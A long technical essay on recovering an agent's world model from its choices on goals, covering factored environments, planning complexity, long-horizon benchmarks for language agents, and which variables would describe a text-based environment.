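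Suppose two processes run side by side without affecting each other, and any history of one can occur with any history of the other. After a given pair of histories, the probability that both processes pass their tests is the product of their separate probabilities. Each process has a table of these probabilities, with a row for every history and a column for every test. The number of core tests is the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. The combined table for both processes is the Kronecker product of the separate tables, which contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the ranks, so processes that need u₁ and u₂ core tests separately need u₁ × u₂ together.

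For example, a switch that tends to stay as it is needs two core tests, because its future depends on whether it is on or off now. Twenty such independent switches need 2^20 core tests. With five actions and 2^20 possible observations, the factor in front of the error bound is about 5.8 quintillion, although 200 probabilities describe all the switches.

An observer who knows that the switches are independent can apply Theorem 4 to each one separately. Each has u = 2 and two possible observations, so the factor is 44 per switch and 880 in total. This works because each switch's future depends only on its own past and the agent's actions. On the original panel, every switch also depends on others, which may in turn depend on more switches, so there may be no small group of switches for which this holds.

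### Parts of the world

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* also shortens the list of states, by limiting recovery to affordances, which are combinations of state and action where the action achieves what the agent intends. For a robot, picking up a block is an affordance when its hand is next to the block, but not when its hand is across the room.

The premise is that the agent's chance of success on a task falls short of the best possible by at most ζ, with a probability of at most β, below one half, that it breaks this limit on any given task. After N attempts, the recovered probability of each outcome of an affordance satisfies

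chance of an error of φ + x or more ≤ ρ^(Nx) / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (N(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√(β(1 − β)). The proof derives this limit for overestimates and underestimates separately, so the chance of either is at most twice as large. With 1,000 attempts, ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, φ is about 0.0175, and the chance of an error above 0.0225 is at most about 1 in 1,300.

This result allows complete failure on some tasks but assumes failures on different tasks are independent. That is doubtful for the tasks in the proof, which test the same transition at slightly different thresholds. An agent that misjudges a transition will probably fail at many neighboring thresholds together, and the observer then cannot average the failures away.

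The paper's experiment tests a related use of partial models. A language model predicts the results of a simulated robot's actions, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. The robot had to move three blocks close together. When the search considered every action, it found no solution within four simulations, and the robot didn't finish within ten steps. When the language model first picked out the feasible actions, the search succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. Partial models also earned more reward with five and seven blocks, though each comparison used only four runs. The experiment shows that restricting a model can make search easier, but it doesn't test whether an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices.

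Lu and colleagues restrict the world model further, to single transitions. They ask the agent to choose between two exact counts. At the sticking door, for example, the robot might choose between exactly 6 and exactly 7 openings in 20 attempts. Exactly k + 1 openings are more likely than exactly k if P is above (k + 1)/21. Since P is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers 6 openings to both 5 and 7. These preferences place P between 6/21 and 7/21, and the midpoint is 0.31.

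These intervals are 1/(N + 1) wide, which gives the O(1/N) term in their Theorem 3.2. The O(δ) term arises because neighboring counts near the true average are almost equally likely. An agent with a failure rate of δ may choose either one across a range of counts that grows in proportion to N, so further attempts don't reduce this part of the error. For the door at N = 20 and δ = 0.1, the two terms total 0.056, about half the error bound of 0.108 from Richens and colleagues.

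In a test with 20 states and N = 100, Lu and colleagues report an error bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues. They used n = 100 in both formulas, but n counts attempts in Lu's formula and sub-goals in Richens's. With 100 attempts in both, Richens's bound would be about 3.7%, so the improvement is smaller than reported.

They also tried the certificates in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent planned with a model it had learned from limited experience. It consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but on the writing task it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The certificates had therefore identified accurate parts of the model.

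Outside the certified transitions, an observer who wrongly assumes that the agent is competent can recover a false model. Theorem 3.3 considers an agent whose failure rate is above f on every goal in some set, where f is larger than the assumed rate δ. Lu and colleagues show how to construct a different world in which the same behavior does meet the assumed rate. Some transition probability in that world differs from the true one by more than

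(f − δ) V / ( (2 − δ) n )

where V is the best possible chance of success. For f = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V = 0.6 and n = 41, the difference is about 0.003. This is a minimum, so the false model could be much further from the truth.

For an arbitrary model that makes the agent look competent, the guaranteed difference is smaller by a factor of |S|, because the mismatch can be spread over all possible next states. On the panel, this reduces the guaranteed difference from 0.003 to about 3 in a billion. If the false model has the same variables and parents as the true one, the inequality from Osband and Van Roy implies that the mismatch can be spread over only mv = 40 table entries, so at least one entry must be wrong by about 0.00008.

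Lu and colleagues argue that Theorem 3.3 also implies that 1/n is the best possible rate for certified transitions. But the theorem concerns an agent that fails on the goals in question, so it doesn't by itself show how precisely an observer can recover a competent agent's model.

### Factoring and restriction

Unlike restriction, factoring describes the world with fewer numbers without leaving any of it out. The panel's 800 table entries cover every configuration. To reach 800 flat rows by restriction alone, an observer would have to ignore all but about 1 row in 6,500, and each remaining row would still have more than a million entries.

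The two approaches also fail differently. A restricted model gives no prediction once a plan leaves the states it covers. If it covers 90% of states and each step leads to a random state, only about 12% of 20-step trajectories stay within the model. A factored model always gives a prediction, but one overlooked parent can make it wrong in half of all configurations, with no sign that a parent is missing.

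An observer can also combine the two. For example, if the agent can use only two of the panel's five actions, 320 of the 800 table entries describe everything those actions can do, and only those entries need certificates.

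## Whether any agent can be competent enough in a factored world

A recovery bound applies only to agents that meet its premise. For the panel of 20 switches, the factored bound assumes an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success on goals about 89,000 sub-goals deep. Factoring makes the model small but does not make planning easy, so there may be no agent that can do this. In that case, the bound is true but applies to no agent.

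### Small models, hard plans

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies planning without chance events. A state is a list of conditions, each true or false. An agent can use an operator when its preconditions hold, and the operator then makes its postconditions true or false. The planner knows every operator and must decide whether some sequence of them leads from the start to the goal.

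Bylander proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Researchers generally assume that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

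The proof turns a computation into a planning problem. A Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, reads and rewrites one square of a tape at a time. If its memory is limited, a limited number of conditions can record the symbol in each square, the reading head's position and the machine's internal state. Each rule of the machine becomes one operator per square. A plan that reaches "the machine has accepted" exists exactly when the computation accepts, so a fast planner could quickly predict the outcome of any computation with limited memory.

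Factoring describes such a world compactly because each operator involves only a few conditions, but the plans can be exponentially long. Simplifying the operators further may not help much. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) notes that planning is NP-hard even with one precondition and one postcondition per operator, so there is presumably no fast method for it. The exact complexity of this case is still open.

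Bylander's result does not apply directly to the recovery theorems. In a communicating environment every goal state is reachable, so the answer to the planner's question is always yes. The agent doesn't have to find a plan, because "eventually" sets no deadline and random actions will eventually reach any state. But the theorems' full premise covers every goal up to depth n, and some of those goals have deadlines. A chain of 50 sub-goals of the form "at the next step" gives the agent exactly 50 steps.

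### A compact model without a compact policy

A good policy might be hard to find even if it is short, as is true of solutions to many hard problems. For example, it can take a long time to find a way to color a network with three colors so that no two neighbors match, but the coloring itself is a short list. An agent might therefore acquire a short policy through long training.

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, shows that this is impossible for some factored processes, under a standard assumption. The proof uses a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur has limited computing time and can toss coins. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is yes. If the answer is yes, Merlin can always succeed. If it is no, Arthur almost certainly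 rejects whatever Merlin replies. Every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind with a polynomial number of rounds.

Allender and colleagues make Arthur's memory the state of a factored process, with one variable per bit. The agent plays Merlin, and each of its actions sends a 0 or a 1. Because Arthur is an ordinary computer, each bit has only a constant number of parents. The agent earns a reward if Arthur accepts, so the best expected reward is proportional to Merlin's best chance of convincing Arthur.

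If a small circuit could play Merlin well, anyone could answer the original question by simulating both players a few times, so every problem in PSPACE would have small circuits. Complexity theorists widely believe this is false. The argument works even for policies that earn only a polynomially small fraction of the best reward.

A game of T steps translates into a goal of the kind the recovery theorems use: a chain of T "next step" sub-goals, the last of which requires Arthur's acceptance bit to be on. Adding an action that sets every bit at random makes the environment communicating, and the sub-goals can rule out its use. Unless the standard assumption is wrong, no policy of polynomial size can keep its failure rate below a fixed δ < 1 on every goal of depth T in such a family of worlds.

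Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler example. The process first draws a logical formula at random, and the agent must then bet on whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies it. The best policy must bet correctly on every formula, so a compact and fast version would solve satisfiability, a problem that researchers believe has no small circuits. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in a broad class of processes, small constant-depth circuits can represent the dynamics and rewards, but only exponentially large ones can represent the long-run value of each action.

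These results limit agents that are both compact and fast. A short program with the factored model could still play Merlin perfectly by searching through all continuations before each move, which takes little memory but exponential time. No physical agent has that much time in a large world, so in some factored worlds no physical agent can meet the full premise, which covers every goal of depth n.

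### How far away "eventually" can be

A goal can take very many steps to reach even when planning is trivial. For example, suppose a binary counter has 20 digit switches, 19 carry switches and two actions, tick and reset. Reset turns every switch off. Each tick flips the first digit, and it flips each other digit if the carry switch just below that digit is on. After a tick, a carry switch is on if its own digit and the carry switch below it were both on before the tick, and is off otherwise. The first carry switch depends only on the first digit. No variable has more than two parents, so at most 312 probabilities describe the counter.

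Digit m first turns on 2^(m−1) + m − 1 ticks after a reset. For the 20th digit this is 524,307 ticks, and each further digit roughly doubles the number. A 60-digit counter running at a million ticks per second would take about 18,000 years to turn on its last digit.

The counter is still communicating over the configurations that can occur, because the agent can always reach any of them by resetting and then ticking. The goal "eventually have the last digit on" has depth 1, and an optimal agent achieves it with probability 1, whether the counter has 20 digits or 60.

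Random actions also succeed with probability 1, but they can take too long to be practical. Each reset destroys all progress, so turning on the last digit of a 10-digit counter takes 521 ticks in a row. An agent that chooses between tick and reset by tossing a coin would need about 10^157 steps on average.

Adding a deadline removes the absurdity, but the recovery bound then no longer covers the whole world model. If the agent has only 1,000 steps, no policy can turn on the 20th digit, so the best possible chance of success is zero. Every agent achieves the required fraction of zero, including one that knows nothing about that digit. The bound can therefore cover only the transitions that an agent can attempt often enough before the deadline.

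### Repeated failures

Lu and colleagues argue that no imperfect agent stays competent on deep enough goals. In their Proposition 3.1, they make essentially the same assumptions about the environment as Richens and colleagues. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, non-optimal and Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current state and the goal. They conclude that for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is some goal, possibly very deep, on which the agent's chance of success is less than (1 − δ) times the best possible.

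The proof starts with a goal on which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by a fraction γ. It then constructs a longer goal that repeats the first N times in a row, with a return to the starting state each time. The agent's chance of success on the longer goal, relative to the best possible, is less than (1 − γ)^N. This drops below 1 − δ, the minimum allowed by a failure rate of δ, once N reaches log(1 − δ)/log(1 − γ). An agent that falls short by 1% would exceed a failure rate of 0.5 after 69 repetitions.

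This argument assumes that the agent makes the same mistake in every round. But the repeated goal is a different goal, so a policy can respond to it differently. An agent with memory could be optimal on every goal except one, and its failure rate would then be the same at every depth beyond that goal's.

For agents without memory, the proposition is true for a simpler reason. Suppose the goal is to push at the closed door and later, at the same closed door, to wait. A deterministic Markovian policy always takes the same action in the same state for a given goal, so it can't do both. It always fails at this depth-2 goal, which an optimal agent would achieve with probability 1. Proposition 3.1 therefore shows that general agents need memory. The agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues can use their whole history, so the proposition does not rule out a uniform failure rate for them.

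Real agents may still repeat their mistakes. At a depth of 89,000, a goal for the panel contains about 44,400 attempts. If an agent has a chance of losing its place on each attempt, it can keep its failure rate below 10% only if that chance is below about 1 in 420,000.

### What the recovery tests require

The recovery proof needs much less than competence at every goal, because it uses the failure rate only to limit which branch the agent can pick. We can assume that limit directly by requiring that the highest achievable chance of success on the chosen branch be at least (1 − δ) times that on the other. The recovery bound then holds even for an agent that would lose track of its progress after a hundred attempts. On the panel, choosing the right branch takes one table entry and a binomial calculation, with no planning.

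This greatly weakens the hardness objection, but the theorem now assumes that the agent can judge well which of two long tasks is more feasible, and its record of completed tasks doesn't directly measure that. An agent could be excellent at ordinary work and still choose badly between "at most 13,300 successes in 44,400 attempts" and "more than 13,300".

Factoring reduces the number of steps needed by an agent that must actually carry out the goals. If every switch on the panel behaves like a fair coin, any particular setting of three parents comes up once in 8 steps on average, so 44,400 attempts take about 356,000 steps. A given complete configuration comes up once in about a million steps, so the 117 million attempts required by the flat bound would take about 122 trillion steps.

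Learning theorists have found the same advantage. The diameter of an environment is the travel time between the two states that are farthest apart. *Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs* (2020) replaces the diameter with a "factored diameter", which measures connectivity separately for each variable and each setting of its parents. In one of the paper's examples, the factored diameter is smaller than the ordinary one by a factor that grows with the square of the example's size.

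The difference can even be infinite. *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2020) describes two identical four-state processes running side by side. The sum of their states is either always even or always odd, so half of the joint states are unreachable from any given start, but a learner can still easily master each process separately. The flat recovery theorem does not apply to this pair, though factored tests of each process still work.

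A target set can be large and still take many steps to reach. The goal "the last digit is on" covers half of the counter's possible switch settings, but it is 524,307 ticks away.

Average-case bounds, such as Nayebi's, allow an agent to fail completely on a small share of the test goals. This helps an agent with isolated blind spots, but not one that can slip on any attempt. To keep its average failure rate low enough for Nayebi's bound on the panel, an agent that must complete the goals could slip only once in about 290 million attempts. Even with averaging, the full premise would still fail in the worlds that Allender and colleagues construct. They remark that, for a suitable choice of problem, every small policy does badly on a non-negligible fraction of states.

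Ordinary environments may be easier than these constructions. Bylander identifies several kinds of planning problem that a computer can solve quickly. In one, each operator has a single postcondition and can require conditions to be true but not false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is of this kind, since one can always unstack everything and then build the required towers from the table up. No condition has to become true or become false more than once, so the number of steps is at most twice the number of conditions.

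Finding the shortest plan can still be NP-hard in even simpler problems, but the recovery tests have no deadline, so an agent doesn't need the shortest plan. In environments with short routes like these, the difficulty of planning is a weak objection, and the remaining obstacle is staying reliable over tens of thousands of attempts.

### What language agents complete now

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how many dependent steps a task requires. Its agents work in a terminal, where each turn is a batch of commands followed by their output. The paper defines a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the last output before it can choose the next commands. To estimate depth, the researchers tell the agent its turn limit, from 1 to 80, and record the smallest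 limit at which either of two models passes.

Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from six existing datasets. Of the machine-generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed at most three turns, even though many of these tasks involve a lot of work. They then built 105 deeper tasks and tested six current models on them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. No model passed half of the tasks.

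Their largest limit, 80 turns, is about a thousandth of 89,000, but turns and sub-goals are different units. A script counts as one turn even if it loops and branches, so a short script could run all 44,400 attempts on the panel in one turn by checking the three parents, taking the action when they have the right values, and counting the results. Conversely, "eventually have the server running" is a single sub-goal, even if the agent has to diagnose a series of unforeseen errors.

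| Task | Goal depth | Steps in the environment | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt one panel transition 44,400 times | about 89,000 | about 356,000 | 1, with a script |
| Turn on the counter's 20th digit | 1 | 524,307 | 1, with a script |
| Start a server after fixing 16 unforeseen errors in sequence | 1 | at least 16 | at least 16 |

Goal depth is a severe obstacle for an agent without a script. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, all small or now old, on tasks with a controlled number of dependent steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell roughly geometrically as steps were added, as it would if each step had a fixed chance of going wrong. In one task, models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to reveal the next. Seven of the models always succeeded with two links, but with 16 links the best succeeded only a third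 of the time. If this pattern holds for stronger models, even an agent that gets each step right 99.99% of the time would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of completing 89,000 steps.

Language agents can avoid much of this decay by using programs. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles that require tracking an exact state through a sequence of operations. When the models reasoned only in text, accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. On permutation puzzles, accuracy was 76–94% with tools and 17–42% without them. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, is now old, but the reason tools help isn't specific to older models, since a program can track the state without accumulating errors. Any test of a language agent's competence at deep goals therefore has to specify whether the agent may write programs.

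A third unit is hours of human work, which *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses to group computer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes, but no model fully completed more than 10% of those that would take 137 to 163 minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that human time measures how demanding a task is, and that the length of an agent's run can be misleading because repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by counting the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, such as 8 to find and buy a pair of headphones online. In its tests, GPT-5 variants and Claude models still did worse as this number grew.

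Human time does not convert to goal depth at a fixed rate. At one step per second, a person would need about four days for the panel goal, which has a depth of 89,000, and six days for the counter goal, which has a depth of 1. Neither goal involves a difficult decision after the first, but two hours of office work may require judgment throughout, even with few sub-goals. The falling success rates on long tasks are therefore good evidence that language agents do not meet the full premise, but weak evidence about the factored tests, which mostly require an agent to know one probability and to count.

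## What the variables of a language environment would be

A factored bound needs a list of variables. The list is obvious for a panel of switches, but for an agent that reads and writes text, someone has to decide what counts as the state, and that decision determines whether a recovery theorem applies.

### The whole text as the state

The most cautious choice is to treat the entire text so far as the state, since this leaves out nothing the agent has read or written. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

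Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other. A language environment whose states are texts violates this assumption even if it has few states, because text only grows, so the agent can reach only continuations of the current text. With two tokens and three positions there are only 15 texts, counting the empty one, and the agent still can't return to any of them.

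The procedure requires N attempts at the same transition. When the state is the whole text, a second attempt is impossible, so even the best agent has zero chance of achieving either branch of the goal, and its choice between them gives no information about the transition.

Even a single attempt fails, because the agent marks its choice of branch with its first action, and that action becomes part of the text. Any later text contains one marker or the other, so only one branch can lead to it. In proofs about hidden states, Nayebi lets the agent report its bet through a separate channel that doesn't affect the environment. That would remove this problem, but one attempt would still show only whether the transition's probability is above or below one half.

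The state could instead be only the last 1,000 tokens. States could then recur, but the next output may depend on a file the agent saved 2,000 tokens ago. Returning to a state could also take very long. If other people write 500 of the 1,000 tokens, and each of those tokens has an even chance of matching the original, the agent needs about 10^150 tries to get the same text back.

### Features that recur

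A feature is anything we can compute from the history, such as whether a file is saved. An agent can save a file, edit it and save it again, so the feature returns to an earlier value even though the history never repeats. Factored goals refer only to feature values, so they avoid the failure of the flat proof if two conditions hold.

One condition is that the agent can always get back to the required values. Richens and colleagues prove this for a finite list of states, but a growing text has no such list. A weaker assumption is enough, namely that from every text the agent can reach the required values within a fixed number of steps with a probability of at least 10%. The chance that it fails 100 such attempts in a row is then at most about 1 in 38,000, and if it keeps trying, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

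The other condition is that the features predict their own next values. The chance that the file will be saved after a given command must be the same in every text where the relevant features have the same values. The features don't have to predict anything else, such as the wording of the next message.

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a colleague answers 60% of first requests, 40% of second requests and 20% of later ones. If the only feature is whether the agent can send a request, that feature always recurs but doesn't determine the chance of an answer. A perfect agent asked about 20 requests changes its bet at 5 answers, which gives an estimate of 0.25, and no request has that chance. Adding the number of past requests as a feature makes the predictions exact, but the agent can send a first or second request only once. The observer can therefore recover only the 20% chance for later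 requests, which can happen many times.

### Four candidate lists

Suppose an agent maintains 30 project files and emails a colleague, who approves or rejects its changes. The agent writes commands and messages, and reads command output and replies. The table compares four kinds of variable that could describe this environment, with illustrative counts.

| Variables | How many | Parents of each | Does the agent observe them? |
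|---|---|---|---|
| Token positions | 1,000 | Up to 999 for a new token | Yes |
| Facts asserted in the text | 200,000 possible facts | Unclear, often many | It sees the claim, but not whether it is true |
| File and database fields | 120 | About 3 | When it checks |
| The colleague's beliefs | Unknown | Unknown, possibly many old messages | No |

The variables could be token positions. A token already in the text stays there, so all the uncertainty is about the next one, which can depend on any earlier token. Even if it depended on only two, its table would have 10^10 settings and 100,000 next values for each, or 10^15 entries for every action. Each position also changes only once, from empty to filled. Counting positions back from the end of the text allows values to recur, such as a full stop as the last token, but does not make the table smaller.

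**Asserted facts.** With 100 names and 20 relations that can hold between two of them, there are 200,000 possible facts. A sentence stays in the text after it stops being true, so the variable would have to be the latest statement on each subject. The agent can also write these statements itself. If the goal is for the text to say that a file is saved, the agent can succeed every time by typing "the file is saved", so the observer would recover a fact about what the agent types, not about what is on the disk. Restricting the variables to text that the environment produces, such as a directory listing, prevents this.

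The variables could be file or database fields. Suppose each file has four on/off fields: open, saved, locked and shared. Programmers write explicit rules for such fields, so each usually has few parents. Whether a save succeeds might depend on whether the file is open and whether it is locked. If a command changes at most four fields at random, adding up their errors gives a depth of about 3,600 for a row error of 0.1 at δ = 0.1.

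These fields leave out the contents of the files, which are again long texts. The fields are enough to predict whether a save will succeed, but not whether the colleague will like the report. An intermediate choice is to add the few parts of the contents that matter, such as the total in a budget.

The colleague's beliefs would be among the variables. Whether the colleague approves a change may depend on whether they think the draft is final or trust the agent's figures. Those beliefs can depend on messages from weeks ago and on conversations the agent never saw. Some of them can't recur, since nobody can go back to never having seen the draft.

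Leaving the beliefs out usually gives the remaining variables more parents. Suppose the colleague has busy and free periods that last for days. If we know which kind of period it is, that one variable predicts the chance of a reply. Otherwise, every recent reply or silence is evidence about the period, so the next reply depends on a long stretch of the past.

Actions, like states, are too numerous to test one by one. There are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens, and the number of test goals grows in proportion to |A|. But a goal can specify a set of messages, such as all those that ask for approval, and the factored argument still works if every message in the set has the same chance of success. If tact affects the chance of success, that chance varies within the set, and the agent's choice of wording partly determines the estimate.

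### Rules shared by many objects

A fixed list of 120 fields is out of date as soon as the agent creates a 31st file, because the list has no table for the new file's fields. The agent also can't repeat some events with the same object, such as creating a file or opening an email for the first time.

A shared rule is a transition rule that applies to every object of a kind. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe a state as a set of objects, each with a class and attributes. Their main example is a taxi that carries passengers around a grid. A move north adds one to the taxi's position unless the taxi touches a wall to its north, and this rule holds for every wall and every location.

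Their rules depend on terms, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the taxi touches a wall to the north". A term can summarize many variables. This one depends on the positions of the taxi and all 26 walls, so it could have dozens of parents in an ordinary factored table, but it enters the rule as a single yes-or-no value.

The learner finds out which terms matter by comparing situations in which an action had the same effect. If the taxi moves east by one both when it touches a wall to the west and when it doesn't, the learner drops the western wall from the condition for that move. It can drop each term only once per effect, which keeps the number of observations small. For one action and one attribute, Diuk and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most

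h(ge + e + 1) + h − 1

informative observations, where g is the number of terms, e is the largest number of different effects and h is the number of types of effect. Moving north involves seven terms, one effect and two types of effect (adding to a value and setting it), so the limit is 19, whatever the size of the grid.

They compared this learner with one that knew the parents of each variable but had no shared rules. The table shows how many steps each took to learn the best policy from six test positions, averaged over 100 runs.

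| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps without shared rules | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.9 times |
| Steps with shared rules | 529 | 821 | 1.6 times |

The guarantee covers only deterministic rules. It also counts only steps on which something changes, and in the worst case a learner may see exponentially many failed actions first. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) extends the approach to rules with random effects, with a method that learns the probability of each effect when the conditions and the possible effects are known in advance.

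Someone also has to supply the objects. For the video game *Pitfall*, Diuk and colleagues wrote a program that picked out objects on the screen by color. *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (2018) also assumes that the learner knows which objects interact, and that each object's next state depends on at most one-to-one interactions. The second assumption allows copying one file over another but not merging three files.

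No published theorem appears to use shared rules for recovery, but the factored argument suggests how they would help. Suppose each of the ten kinds of command in the file example names one file, for 300 actions in total, and each field has three parents among the fields of its own file. Separate tables for every field contain 120 × 8 × 300 = 288,000 probabilities. With shared rules, the observer needs only one set of tables for the file a command names and another for the files it doesn't name, which together contain 2 × 4 × 8 × 10 = 640 probabilities. With 60 files instead of 30, the separate tables contain 1.15 million probabilities, and the shared tables still contain 640.

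Shared rules also let the agent repeat events that happen only once to each object. It can try to create a file N times by using N different files. To recover the 60% chance that a colleague answers a first request, the observer can ask about first requests to many different colleagues, if they all respond alike. The goal must refer to the same object before and after the action, which is possible if the state records which file the last command named, as a text history always does.

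Sharing a rule across variables reduces the number of questions but not the depth. If one command can change 60 fields at random, the prediction errors for those fields still add up, even if one rule produces all the predictions. The rule must also apply equally to every variable that shares it. If saves fail more often for files on a network drive, the agent's choice of files again affects the estimate.

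### Repeated sub-problems

Sometimes whole procedures repeat. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) divides the states into parts and treats two parts as equivalent if their states match one to one, with the same transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a robot that collects garbage in a large building may meet only a few types of room.

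Let M be the number of states in the largest part, counting its exits, and R the number of different kinds of part. Wen and colleagues prove a regret bound in which M√R replaces the |S| of an earlier bound for the same kind of learner. One factor of √|S| becomes √(MR), because there are fewer distinct states to learn. The other becomes √M, because an action can lead to at most M next states. The learner must know from the start how the states are divided into parts and which parts are equivalent.

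*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) notes that the algorithm behind this bound doesn't learn a hierarchical policy, meaning one that chooses among solutions to sub-problems. This matters little for recovery, because the observer needs only the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent takes 100 documents through approval one after another, and each document follows one of three procedures with 12 stages, including exits. Treating each stage of each document as a separate state gives about 1,200 states and 1.44 million possible transitions per action. An observer who knows which procedure each document follows needs to consider only 3 × 12² = 432 possible transitions per action. This count is inferred from the structure, since Wen and colleagues don't prove any results about recovery.

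The required depth doesn't change, because each stage has at most 12 possible next stages in either description. Repetition does solve the problem of stages that never return. A document the colleague has approved can't become a first draft again, but the agent can make its next attempt with another document.

The saving depends on the documents coming one at a time. If all 100 are in progress together, the state must record the stage of every document, which gives up to 12^100 combinations. Treating each document as an object with its own stage helps a lot if the documents don't influence one another, whereas dividing the list of combinations into parts helps little.

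### Irrelevant variables

An inbox also contains news, advertisements and other people's conversations. These can follow complicated patterns, but many are irrelevant to the agent's work. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, compare such variables to birds flying over a forest trail, whose movements are correlated over time but don't matter to a hiker.

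In their setting, the agent can influence at most c of the m variables, and the learner doesn't know which. The others change independently of the agent's actions and affect neither the controllable variables nor the reward. Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of episodes a learner needs is polynomial in v^c, |A|, the episode length and log m. The number also grows as 1/η², where η is a lower limit on the best chance of reaching any reachable controllable state.

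With 1,000 on/off variables, seven of them controllable, v^c is 128 and the natural logarithm of m is about 7. A flat list would have about 10^301 states. Ordinary factored learning doesn't help in the worst case, because the irrelevant variables may all be parents of one another.

A recovery bound could also ignore the uncontrollable variables. If the observer knows which seven variables are controllable, each goal can fix their values and leave the other 993 free. The bound for flat states then applies to 128 states, and a row error of 0.1 at δ = 0.1 requires a depth of about 28,000. This follows from the factored argument and is not a result of Efroni and colleagues. The recovered model covers only the controllable variables, though the agent may know nothing about the rest. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test.

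If the observer doesn't know which variables are controllable, the logarithm probably disappears. A learner sees the values of all 1,000 variables after every step, so each episode provides evidence about all of them, but an observer who asks about one variable at a time needs a number of questions proportional to m.

Efroni and colleagues explain that certifying a variable as irrelevant can also be infeasible, because an action's effect on it may be tiny or may appear only in a state that is hard to reach. Their learner instead builds up a set of variables that it can certify as controllable and that is sufficient for exploration. Hard-to-reach states are less of an obstacle for an observer who can give the agent goals, because the agent does the planning, but tiny effects remain hard to detect.

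Few parts of an office are irrelevant in this strict sense. The agent can't control the colleague's calendar, but a busy week delays the colleague's replies, so the calendar belongs with the controllable variables. Each on/off variable of this kind doubles v^c.

### Hidden factors that observations reveal

The learning results discussed so far assume that someone has listed the variables, or at least the objects or parts. In *Provable Rich Observation Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Latent States*, Misra, Liu and colleagues study a learner that sees only complex observations, such as camera images, generated at random from a hidden factored state. They assume that each observation contains enough information to identify the hidden state. Their learner discovers the factors using a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of factors and depends only weakly on the number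 of possible observations.

Many texts about software report the values of underlying variables. A status page may have thousands of possible wordings, but each one shows which files are open, saved and locked. A decoder, which is a rule that turns the page into those values, would let the observer write down the set of texts in which a given file is saved, which wasn't possible when the variables were unknown. The factored recovery bound would then apply to the decoded variables, though this is an inference. The observer would still have to learn the decoder from samples of the environment, because the agent's choices don't supply one.

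A small decoding error can matter when there are many variables. If the decoder misreads each of the 120 fields once in 1,000 times, independently of everything else, it can shift each estimate by 0.001 and add 0.24 to the row error. An agent that can choose its texts could increase the error further by making most of its attempts in situations that the decoder misreads.

The assumption fails for the colleague's beliefs. "Thanks, looks good" may come from someone who checked every figure or from someone who read only the subject line. No decoder can tell which from the message alone, and adding earlier messages may not be enough either.

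### Variables that stay hidden

Suppose the colleague answers 80% of requests when free and 20% when busy, and the agent can't tell whether the colleague is free or busy. If both are equally likely, the chance of an answer is 50%. As Nayebi explains, the chance of success on a test goal is then a mixture over all the hidden states that fit what the agent has seen. A good choice therefore no longer isolates one transition probability.

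Cifuentes still recovers hidden transitions because the goals in that theorem name the hidden states. For example, a goal might be to send 20 requests while the colleague is free and get at most 15 answers. The proof requires only a count of successes, so it should extend to factored goals, though nobody appears to have published that extension. The agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it. But checking the agent's competence would require someone who knows when the colleague was free, and when the hidden state is a belief, there may be no such person.

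Acting at random is optimal in that proof, but an agent typing tokens at random would need about 10^100 tries to produce one particular 20-token message. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if faster success counted for more.

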